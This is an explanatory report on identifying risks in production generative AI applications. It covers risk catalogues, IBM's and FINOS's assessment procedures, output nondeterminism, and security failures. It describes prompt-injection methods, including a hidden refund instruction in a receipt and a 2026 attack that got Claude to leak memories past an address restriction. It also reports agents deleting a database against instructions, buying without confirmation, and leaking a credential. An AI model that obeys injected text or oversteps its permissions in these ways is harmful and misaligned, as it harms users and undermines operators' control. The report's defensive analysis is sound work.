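# Systematic risk identification for generative AI applications in production

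## What a generative AI application is and what counts as a risk

A generative AI application is a software product built around a generative model, a program that produces new text, images or code in response to an input. In most of these products, the developer combines a large language model (LLM), which generates text, with instructions, data sources, filters and connections to other software. Examples include customer-service assistants and tools that search a company's documents. An agent is an application in which the model chooses and carries out actions through software tools.

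AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* shows some of the range of generative AI applications. It describes a pilot, organised from Singapore, that paired 17 applications with specialist testing firms. The applications summarised text, extracted data, translated, wrote code and answered questions from documents, in settings that included hospitals, airports and banks. Twelve served internal users and five served external users, and 12 of the 17 kept a person in the loop.

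Risk identification means finding out what can go wrong with a generative AI application, both before launch and in production, when real customers or staff depend on it. Problems in production are harder to foresee because people can type anything. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) describes the range of possible inputs as open and unlimited in meaning, so developers cannot try them all or easily measure how many kinds they have covered.

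### One request from start to finish

Suppose a customer tells an online shop's assistant that an order arrived broken and asks for a refund. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses a similar refund dispute to explain how agents work. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from IMDA, a Singapore government agency, covers the parts of the application that the message passes through.

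An input filter first checks the message for problem content and can block it or remove details such as a card number before the model receives it. The application then assembles the text the model will read, which includes the system prompt, the customer's message and any earlier conversation. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, which the customer normally doesn't see. The shop's system prompt might tell the model to be brief, discuss only orders and promise no refund before checking eligibility.

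The model also needs the shop's current refund policy, so the application searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the text. The model then answers from these passages, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

In a simple chatbot, the model's output is the reply. In an agent, it may be a tool call, which is short structured text that names a piece of software and the values to pass to it, such as the order-lookup tool and an order number. The surrounding program reads the call, runs the lookup, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. This loop can repeat several times, for example to look up an order, check refund eligibility and pay the refund. A check on each tool call can stop unsafe or invalid calls before they run. Once the model produces a reply, the output filter screens it for harmful, misleading or private material,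 and whatever passes goes to the customer.

Many applications lack some of these parts. A tool that summarises meetings, for example, may have no document search and no ability to take actions. Each part a developer adds is another place where a request can go wrong.

### Why a test of the model does not test the application

Model developers test their models before release, and researchers test them again afterwards. Most of these tests examine the model by itself. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, with no system prompt and no tools, so that the results would reflect only the model. This is a sensible way to compare models, but the shop's customer never uses the model by itself.

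The parts an application adds to a model change what the model does. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo et al., 2025) cites experiments in which LLMs became less safe when document retrieval was added, or when the wording or length of the system prompt changed slightly. Fine-tuning a model, or training it further on one's own data, can weaken its safeguards even when the data are harmless. A good safety score for the model alone may therefore not hold for the product.

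A model's bad test score may also not carry over to the application. An input filter can stop an attack that would have worked on the model alone, and a login page can discourage people from trying one. What counts as a good answer also depends on the product. Goh and colleagues imagine a refund chatbot that receives a message about self-harm. A kind and medically sound reply would pass a general safety classifier, but the company may have decided that its chatbot should not engage with the subject at all. No test of the model alone could detect that failure, because the company sets the rule.

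Their remedy is to test the application from outside, sending inputs and judging outputs as a user would. But output tests can miss internal faults. In IMDA's example, an application that searches documents can retrieve irrelevant ones and still give the right answer, so the tester marks the answer correct and the faulty search goes into production. Finding that fault requires a component test, which examines one part separately or compares the application's behaviour with and without it.

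### Why the same request can get different answers

LLM applications are hard to test largely because they often give different outputs for the same input, which ordinary software usually doesn't do.

An LLM writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

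T is the temperature, a setting that controls how spread out the probabilities are. Hydari and Iqbal give an example with a vocabulary of four tokens that have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The leading token has a probability of 0.637 at a temperature of 1, 0.869 at 0.5, and 0.453 at 2. The program usually draws a token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. Each step builds on the text so far, so one different token can change everything after it. In a chatbot this may change only the wording, but in the refund agent a few tokens separate a call that looks up the order from one that hands the case to a human.

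A model can return different texts for the same request even at temperature zero, when the program takes the top-scoring token every time. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that one open model, given the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

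The cause was the other traffic on the server. A server processes requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy it is, and batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a slightly different sum. When two tokens are nearly tied, that difference is enough to swap their ranking. When the researchers replaced the arithmetic routines with ones unaffected by batch size, all 1,000 texts came out identical. The replacement routines were slower. In a separate trial on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of two versions.

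Even that holds only the model's part constant. Between two runs, the shop may have edited its refund policy, the order database may have changed, a tool may have timed out, or the provider may have updated the model.

This matters much more for some models than for others. Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times and compared the chance of a correct answer on one try with the chance of four correct answers in four tries. For c correct runs out of six, the second figure is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a. A question answered correctly in five of six runs thus scores 83% on the first measure and 33% on the second. Averaged over all the questions, GPT-6.2 Astra, the most reliable model in the study, fell only from 97.8% to 97.5%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, fell from 68.7% to 52.6%.

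That drop is smaller than chance alone would produce. If every question had the same 68.7% chance of success, the model would have answered only about 22% correctly on all four tries. Many of the errors must therefore be on questions that the model gets wrong nearly every time, and a tester who asks once will find those. Intermittent errors are harder to find. If a failure occurs in one run out of six, a single try will miss it five times out of six.

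Agents add more steps at which repeated runs of the same task can diverge. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 15 models, the latest from mid-2026, on general research tasks and simulated customer service. Each agent ran each task five times, with the temperature at zero wherever the model allowed it. The consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, so an agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1 and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. Scores were low across the models, and agents that could solve a task often failed it on other runs. One successful demonstration is therefore weak evidence that an agent is ready for production.

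### Failure modes, risks, incidents and near misses

A failure mode is a distinct way an application can go wrong. Paying a refund to a customer who is not entitled to one is a failure mode of the shop's agent, even if it has never happened.

A risk is a possible failure together with its likelihood and its harm in a given use, so it depends on the use as well as the failure. In *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that occasionally produces a false summary. The risk may be low for someone summarising a film review but high for someone summarising a legal contract, even though the model and its error rate are the same.

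Engineers often express a risk as probability multiplied by severity. Rabanser and colleagues score the safety of agents this way, with a weight of 0.25 for a minor violation and 1 for a grave one. Four minor violations in 100 tasks and one grave violation in 100 tasks therefore both come to 0.01, though few companies would consider them equally bad. The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with other qualities would hide rare disasters.

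An incident is a failure that happened in use and did harm. Rabanser and colleagues cite the coding assistant of the software company Replit, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. If a permission check had blocked the deletion, the event would have been a near miss, a failure in use that could have done harm but did not. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses "incident" only for actual harm, but some of the other definitions compared in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) also include near misses.

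### Security, operational and governance failures

Failures fall into three broad groups. In a security failure, someone attacks or misuses the application, or data leaks from it. A typical attack is prompt injection, which is input that makes the model act against the developer's intentions. A user can type it, or an attacker can hide it in a web page or document that the model reads.

In an operational failure, the application breaks, slows down or gives a wrong answer during ordinary use, without an attack. For example, a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice, and OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

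Governance failures are failures of the organisation, in which nobody owns the application, or nobody approves, tests or reports as they should. If a team rewrites the system prompt and puts it live without testing it, that is a governance failure even if the new prompt works. Such failures happen easily because, as Piorkowski and colleagues point out, knowledge of how an AI system works is scattered among the people who built its parts, and a company that licenses a model often receives little detail about how its maker built and tested it.

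One event can belong to all three groups. Suppose a customer of the shop attaches a receipt with a hidden instruction to approve a large refund, and the model follows it. That is a security failure. If the check on tool calls had timed out and let the payment through, the event is also an operational failure. If no manager had ever decided how large a refund the assistant could pay, it is a governance failure too. A company that records the event only as prompt injection may fix the security failure and leave the other two in place.

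### What "systematic" means

Evidence about these failures comes from four sources. In manual review, people read an application's answers and judge them. Automated tests send inputs to the application and use a rule, a person or another model to score the outputs. Incident reports record what went wrong in live use, including failures that no one had tested for before launch. In surveys, users or organisations report what they have experienced, what worries them and what precautions they take.

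An organisation can draw on all four and still identify risks haphazardly. Risk identification is systematic when the organisation has a stated list of risks, repeatable checks for them, recorded results and a rule for updating the list. Without the list, nobody can tell which risks went unexamined. A repeatable check uses the same inputs, criteria and number of runs each time, even though the wording of the outputs will vary. The organisation can then compare failure rates before and after a change.

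The record should include more than the final answer because, as Hydari and Iqbal note, the answer often doesn't show where two runs diverged. For an agent, they recommend logging the text the model received, each tool call and its result, and any decision by a filter. The updating rule matters because both the application and its surroundings change. IMDA advises developers to revisit the risk assessment and repeat the relevant tests after a fix. The shop's rule might require a new entry in the list after every incident or near miss, and a new review whenever the assistant gains a tool.

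## Deciding which risks apply to an application

An organisation can start its list of risks from a published catalogue. Piorkowski and colleagues reviewed catalogues ranging from "top ten" lists to collections of dozens or even thousands of risks. They concluded that the catalogues define the risks adequately but offer little or no guidance on which ones matter for a particular use. A shop that copied a whole catalogue would spend time on risks that don't apply to its assistant, and could still miss some that do.

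### What the catalogues cover

The Generative AI Profile of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. NIST, the US government's standards institute, wrote it for organisations in any sector. It included only risks for which there was already evidence and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. IMDA's Starter Kit lists the five risks that IMDA considers most common for companies using LLM applications, with tests for each.

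A third list is the top ten security risks for LLM applications from OWASP (2026), an open-source community that publishes security guidance for developers and security teams. OWASP updated the list in August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced with OWASP, lists all ten.

| Catalogue | Purpose | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, July 2024 | Managing risk in any sector | Weapons information; confabulation (false content stated confidently); dangerous, violent or hateful content; data privacy; environmental impacts; harmful bias or homogenisation; human-AI configuration (such as over-reliance); information integrity (such as disinformation); information security; intellectual property; obscene or abusive content; value chain and component integration |
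| IMDA, January 2026 | Testing an application before launch | Inaccurate answers, including hallucination; biased decisions; undesirable content; leaks of data; weakness against adversarial prompts |
| OWASP, August 2026 | Securing an application | Prompt injection; sensitive information disclosure; excessive agency; supply chain; data and model poisoning; unbounded consumption; misinformation; hidden context exposure; vector and embedding weaknesses; improper output handling |

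The number of entries in a catalogue is a poor guide to how much it covers. IMDA's "undesirable content" covers material that NIST divides among separate entries for weapons information, hateful content and obscene content. All three catalogues cover false answers, each under a different name. NIST's and IMDA's lists have an entry for bias, but OWASP's, which is about security, does not.

Only OWASP has an entry for excessive agency, meaning that an application has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. If the shop copied its list from NIST or IMDA, no heading would prompt anyone to ask how much money the refund agent can pay out. IMDA wrote its kit for applications that generate text and acknowledges that agents bring new concerns.

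A catalogue for one industry can be more specific. Members of the Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS) wrote the *AI Governance Framework* (2026) for financial firms. One of its examples is a customer-service application that gives investment advice although the firm's licence covers only general account information. None of the three general catalogues has an entry for this risk.

Catalogues also go out of date. *AI Governance Framework v1 Released* (Eberhardt, 2025) counted 34 risks and mitigations in the first FINOS version. FINOS added six pairs in the second, mainly to deal with agents, bringing the total to 46. NIST said in 2024 that it would revise its profile as evidence of further risks emerged, but the mappings in FINOS's *Governance as Code* still refer to the 2024 document.

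### Why the use decides which risks matter

Piorkowski and colleagues at IBM Research designed a framework for narrowing a catalogue of risks to those that apply to one application. They start from a change in how companies obtain models. Developers used to build a model for one problem, such as loan approval, so governing the model also meant governing its use. A foundation model (a general-purpose model such as an LLM) can serve many uses. The same error may be harmless in one use and serious in another, so each use needs its own assessment.

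The framework therefore divides an application into six "entities", each of which can bring its own risks. The *use case* is the broad domain, such as hiring and promotion, and it determines which laws apply. New York City, for example, requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools. The *use* is the specific problem to solve, such as analysing videos of job interviews. The *context* is the circumstances, including who uses the application and where its output goes. A company that shares its interview analyses with outsiders takes on additional risks.

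The other three entities are technical. The *data* are what developers used to train or fine-tune the model. A company can inspect its own fine-tuning data, but model makers rarely disclose their training data, so a buyer has to look for problems in the model's outputs. The *model* is the foundation model. The *prompt* is the input to the model, including the system prompt and anything the user types.

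From this division and from earlier research, Piorkowski and colleagues derive four design requirements:

1. Look for risks in every entity. A company that puts the same model to a second use can then keep its findings about the model and examine only the new use and context.
2. Let the use decide which risks matter. The researchers expect people to make this judgement for the time being, so the framework has to collect the information they will need.
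3. Link each risk to the entities that contribute to it and to the stage of development at which someone can recognise it. If an application will take in personal information, for instance, the team can foresee privacy risks before it has chosen a model. The people who did the fine-tuning should answer questions about fine-tuning.
4. Make the framework usable by people who know little about AI risks.

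Few organisations have an expert on every risk, so the framework is designed only to find "potential risks", meaning risks that seem likely on the available information but that someone still has to check.

### The visitor-centre example

To show how this might work, the research team picked five risks from IBM's own catalogue, the AI Risk Atlas: hallucination, toxic output, prompt injection, restrictions on how a model may be used, and personal information in data. They asked a panel of five AI risk researchers, one of whom co-wrote the paper, when each risk should count as a potential risk. The panel gave 14 conditions, between one and five per risk. The research team then turned the conditions into questions and sorted them into three questionnaires according to the stage at which somebody could answer them.

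The worked example is a conversational agent that answers questions at a tourist attraction's visitor centre, and it covers three of the five risks. The project owner fills in the first questionnaire before anyone has chosen a model. Questions A1 to A5 are open questions about the problem, the expected users, the people affected, the model's role in any larger system and the types of input data. The answers give later reviewers context but don't flag any risks on their own. The owner then states whether people will provide any of the input (A6), whether users could include malicious outsiders (A7), and whether those outsiders could send inputs and see the outputs (A8). At a visitor centre the answer to all three is yes, so prompt injection becomes a potential risk.

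Once the company has selected a model, a data scientist reads its documentation and answers questions B1 to B4, which cover whether the maker screened the training data for hateful or abusive content, whether it found any, and whether and how it removed it. "Not found in the documentation" is a valid answer. The paper suggests flagging toxic output in that case too, since nothing shows that the risk is absent, but leaves the decision to the organisation. The last question, C1, is whether the model's terms of use permit the intended use. Reviewers then decide which of the flagged risks are relevant.

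The example leaves out hallucination on the grounds that its questions are too similar in structure to the others to add anything. But a visitor centre would probably worry first about wrong opening hours or ticket prices. One of the panel's conditions for hallucination would cover this risk, because it applies whenever people provide some of the input to a generative model. However, almost every chatbot takes input from people, so the condition does little to separate applications with a serious hallucination problem from the rest.

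The questions on prompt injection can instead miss a risk that applies. Suppose a company builds an internal tool that summarises incoming email. Its users are all employees, so the owner could reasonably answer no to A7, and the published questions would not flag prompt injection. But an outsider could still attack the tool by hiding an instruction in an email.

Piorkowski and colleagues call their work an initial design and report no test of it on users. Nobody yet knows whether product owners can answer the questions correctly, or whether two owners would produce the same list of risks for the same application. The framework also omits risks that don't belong to any part of the system, such as effects on jobs and communities, and the researchers advise combining it with other methods for those.

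A user test can be simple. In the Australian Government's *Post-assessment survey questions*, people who have completed its AI assessment rate the usefulness of the process and the clarity of the questions from 1 to 5, and say which parts they found hard. Such ratings would show whether people can follow a procedure, but not whether it finds the right risks.

### The FINOS assessment

FINOS's *A heuristic approach to identifying GenAI risks* describes eight steps, lettered A to H, to follow before an application goes live.

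In step A, the team describes what the application will do, whom it will affect and where it will run. This determines how much error is tolerable. FINOS, for example, would give an assistant for internal developers more leeway than one that advises clients on investments. In step B, the team examines the data going in and out. A typical finding is that the application sends customers' addresses to the model or relies on month-old market data. In step C, the team examines the model and its supplier, and might find that nobody has validated the model on the firm's type of data.

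Step D covers consequences, including whether the output only informs people or makes a decision, and whether customers see it. In step E, the team checks the use against laws and regulations. A lender might discover that it can't explain why its application turns people down, which could breach fair-lending rules. Step F covers attacks and other security failures, such as misuse that goes unnoticed because nobody monitors the application.

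In step G, the team compiles its full set of risks, using the FINOS catalogue as a guide, and checks which controls are in place for each. In step H, the team decides on the application and documents the decision.

The order of the steps is sensible because the team has already studied its application from six angles by the time it compiles the list in step G, which makes it less likely to copy the catalogue unthinkingly. But the process depends heavily on what the team knows. IBM's questionnaires specify which answers should be flagged, whereas FINOS leaves most of that to the team's judgement.

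### IMDA's advice on choosing risks

IMDA describes two ways to decide which risks apply. An organisation can start from a comprehensive framework and rate every risk in it for the application, which gives more assurance when the stakes are high. Or it can start from what matters most to the organisation and the people affected, without consulting a framework at first. This is often faster, but the organisation may have to justify its choices later. IMDA says the two can be combined.

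The simple version of IMDA's method is to identify the common ways people will use the application, check which of the five risks apply to each, and decide which of those risks are material. A risk is generally material if a bad output could have legal consequences or damage the organisation's reputation. IMDA also mentions effects on safety, life opportunities, society and national security.

IMDA gives the example of an internal medical chatbot that summarises patients' histories and advises on triage (how urgently a patient needs care and what kind). Inaccuracy is a concern in both uses, because the chatbot could omit a condition from a history or suggest the wrong treatment. Bias is a concern in triage, because the chatbot might systematically recommend a lower level of care for some groups. IMDA suggests that data leakage and adversarial prompts may matter less because the chatbot is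 internal. For leakage, that is reasonable only if everyone who can use the chatbot is allowed to see all the records it reads.

The kit includes the real case of CREX, a startup whose platform turns hotels' invoices and electricity bills into reports on carbon emissions. CREX had not known where to begin identifying risks. It went through its usage scenarios and settled on inaccurate emissions figures as the main risk, followed by attempts to manipulate the platform into reporting zero emissions, and by leaks of customers' data. Bias and undesirable content were not among its key risks, which is plausible for a tool that mostly extracts and adds up figures.

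For a finer ranking, IMDA lists factors that affect the severity and likelihood of a risk. Severity is higher in fields such as health, when vulnerable people are affected, when the application faces the public, or when it connects to other systems through which an attack could spread. Likelihood is higher when the application acts without human oversight, accepts open-ended input, handles complex tasks or uses a fine-tuned model. Human review lowers the likelihood, but less so when there are too many outputs to check properly.

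### The same application under all three procedures

The visitor-centre agent shows how the procedures differ. Neither FINOS nor IMDA discusses this example, so their columns below show how their general steps would apply to it.

| | Piorkowski and colleagues | FINOS | IMDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Could malicious outsiders send inputs and see the outputs? | How could someone attack the agent, and would anybody notice? | Can visitors type anything, and is the agent connected to other systems? |
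| Wrong answers | Will people provide any of the input? | What will visitors do with an answer, and what if it is wrong? | Could the agent invent or omit facts about prices, directions or safety? |
| Offensive answers | Did the model's maker screen its training data and remove abusive content? | Who will see the output, and what harm could it do? | Will children use the agent, and could its answers damage the centre's reputation? |
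| The model | Do its terms of use permit this use? | Has anyone validated it on this type of question? | What did its maker's tests find, and has anyone fine-tuned it? |
| Result | Potential risks for reviewers to assess | Risks matched with controls, and a documented decision | Risks to test, and how thoroughly |

IBM's questions are the easiest to answer consistently, since most need only a yes or no. They are weakest on the risk of wrong answers from the application. The other two procedures cover what visitors will do with the information, which matters because wrong directions on a cliff path could kill someone, while a mistaken ticket price is a nuisance. Of the three, only FINOS has a separate step for law and regulation, and only IMDA covers how much testing each risk should get.

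### How much testing each risk deserves

IMDA's general rule is that higher stakes require more confidence in the results, and so more testing. An organisation can broaden its tests by covering more topics, more complex inputs and more kinds of user intent. It can deepen them by repeating tests, trying subtle variations and unusual cases, and looking at the worst score across runs as well as the average. It should also set a pass mark for each risk before testing starts.

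A risk that isn't material is still worth testing simply, with a small, representative set of inputs. The visitor centre might test answers about safety and prices in depth, but run a short check for leaks if the agent has access only to public information.

IMDA suggests that teams short of money run a well-chosen part of a test set, or run the full set once and repeat only a targeted part, such as the inputs that produced borderline unsafe answers. The second option saves a lot of work but can miss intermittent failures, because testers won't repeat an input whose first answer looks fine. Repeating every input would be safer for the most serious risks.

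### How this step goes wrong

The simplest mistake is to copy a checklist. FINOS's *Governance as Code* describes teams that add a compliance checklist after designing the system, when a serious finding means a costly redesign. A copied list can also look complete when it isn't. For example, a team whose agent can issue refunds may believe it has finished once it marks all five of IMDA's risks as tested, even if those five don't cover the risks of issuing refunds.

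Some risks are missing from general catalogues because they come from a company's own rules or trade. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI* (2025), which applies a specialised risk list to investment management and capital markets, recommends that technologists work with subject experts to anticipate these. For example, a compliance officer would know what advice the firm's licence allows, which an engineer might not think to check. Other risks come from how staff behave around the application. *The Mitigating Hidden AI Risks Toolkit*, from the UK Government, covers these unintended consequences, which can arise even when everyone means well.

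Knowledge about an application is often scattered among several people, a problem that is harder to fix with a better list. If one project manager fills in every form, the answers about training data or access rights may be guesses. With IBM's separate questionnaires, questions go to the people most likely to know the answers, but somebody still has to combine those answers. The product owner may know that the agent will serve schoolchildren, while only the data scientist knows that the model's maker published nothing about screening for abusive content. Reviewers need both facts to judge the risk.

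Finally, a list that is right at launch can be wrong a year later. NIST advises organisations to expect people to reuse and repurpose widely deployed AI tools, whatever the developers intended. If the visitor centre later let its agent sell tickets, the answers to A6, A7 and A8 would stay the same. Prompt injection was already on the list, so the questionnaire would raise no new flag, but a successful attack could now cost the centre money. The reviewers would notice the change only if the owner updated the description of the agent's purpose and sent it back to them.

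## Security failures

Eight of the ten entries in the 2026 OWASP list cover the main ways an attacker, a supplier or a careless design can compromise an application. These failures enter through different parts of the application, and only some cause anything unusual that the operator can see in the logs or on the bill.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection works because an LLM receives instructions and data as a single sequence of text. Developers can label the parts, but nothing guarantees that the model will follow only the developer's instructions.

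In direct prompt injection, a user types the attack into the chat box. An operator reading the logs would see an odd message followed by a reply or action that violates the system prompt.

In indirect injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the application reads through document search or a tool. This is harder to spot than direct injection because the customer may be innocent and their message ordinary. Often the only sign is a tool call that nothing in the conversation explains, and an operator can trace it only if the logs include the text the model retrieved.

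The damage depends on what else the application can do. The software developer Simon Willison warns on his blog of a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An application with all three can follow an attacker's instruction to collect private data and send it out. The shop's assistant has all three if it can look up orders, read attachments and send email.

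In 2026, Ayush Paul tricked Claude, Anthropic's assistant, into leaking private information. Claude can draw on memories of a user's earlier conversations, and its web tool can read hostile pages and send data out inside the addresses it requests. Anthropic had therefore restricted the tool to exact addresses that the user had entered or that Claude's search tool had returned. Willison had been impressed by this protection, but Paul found a hole in it. Paul's demonstration showed that the attack was possible, not that any criminal had used it.

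Developers can also remove one of the three ingredients. After a 2025 report on a connector between AI models and Atlassian's business software, Willison recommended blocking the route by which data could leave. He argued that the connector should not post replies an attacker might see unless a person had confirmed them first.

### Disclosure of sensitive information

Sensitive information can leak through almost any part of an application. The model may reveal parts of its training data, which attackers can try to extract with carefully chosen queries, as SC Media reports. Some providers also train their models on customers' messages, so one person's message could appear in an answer to someone else.

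An application's document search may run with the application's permissions instead of the user's, and so fetch a file that the user has no right to see. The log would then contain one customer's question next to another customer's record, but the operator would notice only by comparing the two.

An application can also leak information that never appears in its answers. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez et al., 2026) examined the websites and mobile apps of nine well-known chatbot services. The researchers found that several providers sent conversation titles, prompts or screenshots to advertising and tracking companies, often with a persistent identifier that could link the material to a person. Some services also gave conversations public web links with no access control, which let trackers read the whole conversation. The researchers reported their findings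 to the providers and to European data protection authorities.

These leaks happened without an attack. They came from ordinary tracking software that the developer had installed in the web page or app around the chatbot. An operator who read only the model's inputs and outputs would miss them, as would a tester who judged only the answers. Finding them requires inspecting the traffic that the page or app sends to other companies.

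### Excessive agency

Excessive agency can involve excess functions, permissions, or autonomy. For example, the shop's assistant might have a tool for deleting orders when its job is only to look them up. It might have access to every customer's orders rather than only those of the customer in the chat. It might also be able to pay a large refund without anyone's approval.

The failure is present in the tool connections from the day the developer sets them up. It does no harm until the model makes a bad tool call, either because of a prompt injection or by ordinary mistake. The operator may then see only a valid action by an authorised account, since the application did have permission.

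In *Security event* (2026), Together AI, a company that runs models for other businesses, notified customers of an incident involving some of the prompts they had submitted in June and July. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company had collected samples of customers' prompts for software testing and stored them in a private repository. While working on a public repository, one of the company's AI coding agents published a credential for the private one. An outsider used the credential to download the samples.

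The agent had access to a credential for customer data and could write to a public location, so the leak could happen without anyone fooling it. Taking away either ability would have prevented the leak, and reviewing each change before publication might have too. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, reports that the company has since tightened its rules for coding agents.

### Supply-chain compromise

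Most companies rely on others for parts of an application. They rent access to a model, install open-source software and often send data to a supplier for analysis. A supply-chain failure comes in through one of these outside parts, and even then the application may keep working normally.

In November 2026, Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, learned of a security breach at its supplier Fireworks AI. Fireworks ran open models for Notion's product and classified conversations for Insights, a feature that helps customers understand how they use AI. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) gives a timeline. On the evening of 2 November, Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test data. Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning and deleted its data at Fireworks on 4 November.

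On 6 November, Fireworks said the intruders might have reached customer data after all. Two days later it confirmed the final dataset, which included chat transcripts from the Insights feature. Fewer than 1% of Notion workspaces were affected, and for the vast majority of them, nothing outside the text of the chats identified the author or the workspace. Notion began contacting affected customers on 9 November, the same day Fireworks notified its own customers. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) describes the breach as the company's second in weeks.

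Notion acted quickly, but cutting the connection could not recover what the intruders had already copied. Notion also depended on its supplier for the facts, and the supplier's first account was incomplete. Six days passed between the first warning and the final dataset.

A software component can also be the weak point. NEAR AI (2026), which also runs models for customers, reported that an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran models on its servers. The intruder used one server to reach account details for about 100 users, as well as chat history, settings and logs from 18 agents on an older system. The intruder could also have watched requests as the server processed them on 8 November, including requests in a confidential mode. Customers of such a service may never have heard of SGLang, so they are unlikely to include it in their list of risks.

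### How Dragos traced leaks with two million prompts

An application's owner normally can't see what happens inside a supplier's servers. The security company Dragos found a way to get some evidence from outside. Moore (2026) published the results in *Three breaches, endless leaks* on 19 November.

The study examined inference providers, the companies that run models and answer requests. Customers can send requests to a provider directly or through a router such as OpenRouter, which gives access to many providers through a single connection. Some customers choose zero data retention, which means the provider should not routinely store prompts or responses after processing them.

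From July to November 2026, the Dragos team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique web links and credentials, including keys to empty Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts. These were canary tokens, secrets planted so that the researchers could see whether anyone opened the links or tried the credentials.

The method works because each secret goes into only one request. If somebody later uses a key, the researchers can look up the request that carried it and find the provider, route, time and privacy setting. If they had sent the same key to ten providers, they couldn't tell from its use which one had leaked it.

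That narrows the leak to one route, but a route can include several companies, each of which can read the whole prompt. The researchers could narrow it further by comparing requests. In the largest breach, some of the stolen secrets came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), this indicated that the attacker was copying traffic where it first arrived.

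Dragos found evidence that attackers had breached at least three providers, the earliest in mid-July. None of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. They tested some of the keys within hours, looked for more credentials and tried to add their own users, making tens of thousands of calls to AWS in all. One attacker appears to have breached two of the providers, since someone used secrets from both on the same rented server.

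In the other two breaches, the stolen requests included some marked for zero data retention, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community. Under this setting, a provider is not supposed to keep the prompt after processing it, but an intruder can still copy the prompt as it arrives.

**Resellers.** Other leaks happened without a break-in. One marketplace sends each request to the cheapest seller, and several sellers there turned on request logging, which let them read and keep customers' prompts. They used the platform's standard features, according to a summary by Dragos quoted in *Privacy Violations in LLMs* (Schneier, 2026). The sellers seemed to be individuals on home internet connections. One, in France, typed in passwords from two prompts by hand and tested several AWS keys. One of those keys had been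 sent to a different router, which was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers.

**Ignored privacy settings.** Systems at a Chinese AI lab, which Dragos does not name, opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. They did so for about two-thirds of the requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention. This also happened when the prompts went through US companies that resell the lab's models.

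In another case, somebody posted a secret link in a workplace chat 24 days after the request. Six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link. According to The Hacker News, whoever posted it must therefore have been reading a stored copy of the full prompt.

### What the Dragos study cannot show

A canary token reveals a leak only when someone uses it. Dragos would see nothing if a provider stored a prompt, trained a model on it or let an employee read it, but nobody used the link or the key. An attacker who recognised the token could also avoid using it. Three breached providers is therefore a minimum, and the lack of an alert for a provider does not prove that its customers' prompts are safe.

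The study also can't be used to estimate what share of all prompts leak, because its leak rate depends on how the researchers spread their prompts among providers and over time, and they were not trying to imitate ordinary traffic. The couple of hundred AWS keys in the largest breach are about 0.01% of two million prompts, but a customer using that provider during the windows in question would have faced a far higher risk, because the attackers took everything Dragos sent to it at those times.

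Dragos did not see any real customer's data either. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that Dragos inferred the attackers almost certainly copied other customers' requests, because the providers processed those alongside the bait. That inference seems safe if an attacker was copying all incoming traffic.

A stranger who tries a stolen password has a fairly obvious intent, but the reason for opening a link is often less clear. A company's server may open one to collect data or to run an automatic security check. In both cases the company has processed part of a prompt that the customer had asked it not to keep, though collecting data would be much worse.

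### How the providers replied

OpenRouter responded on 22 November. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the company removed three providers and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, the connections through which providers offer particular models. The researchers had flagged some of these, and OpenRouter removed others as a precaution. The company said it had notified all potentially affected customers and that the findings showed no breach of its own systems. It is now adapting the canary method for continuous checks and tracing whether providers forward requests to anyone else.

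Neither Dragos nor OpenRouter has named the three providers it refers to, and Cornelißen points out that they may not be the same three. A company that buys from several providers therefore can't use the study to check its own list of suppliers.

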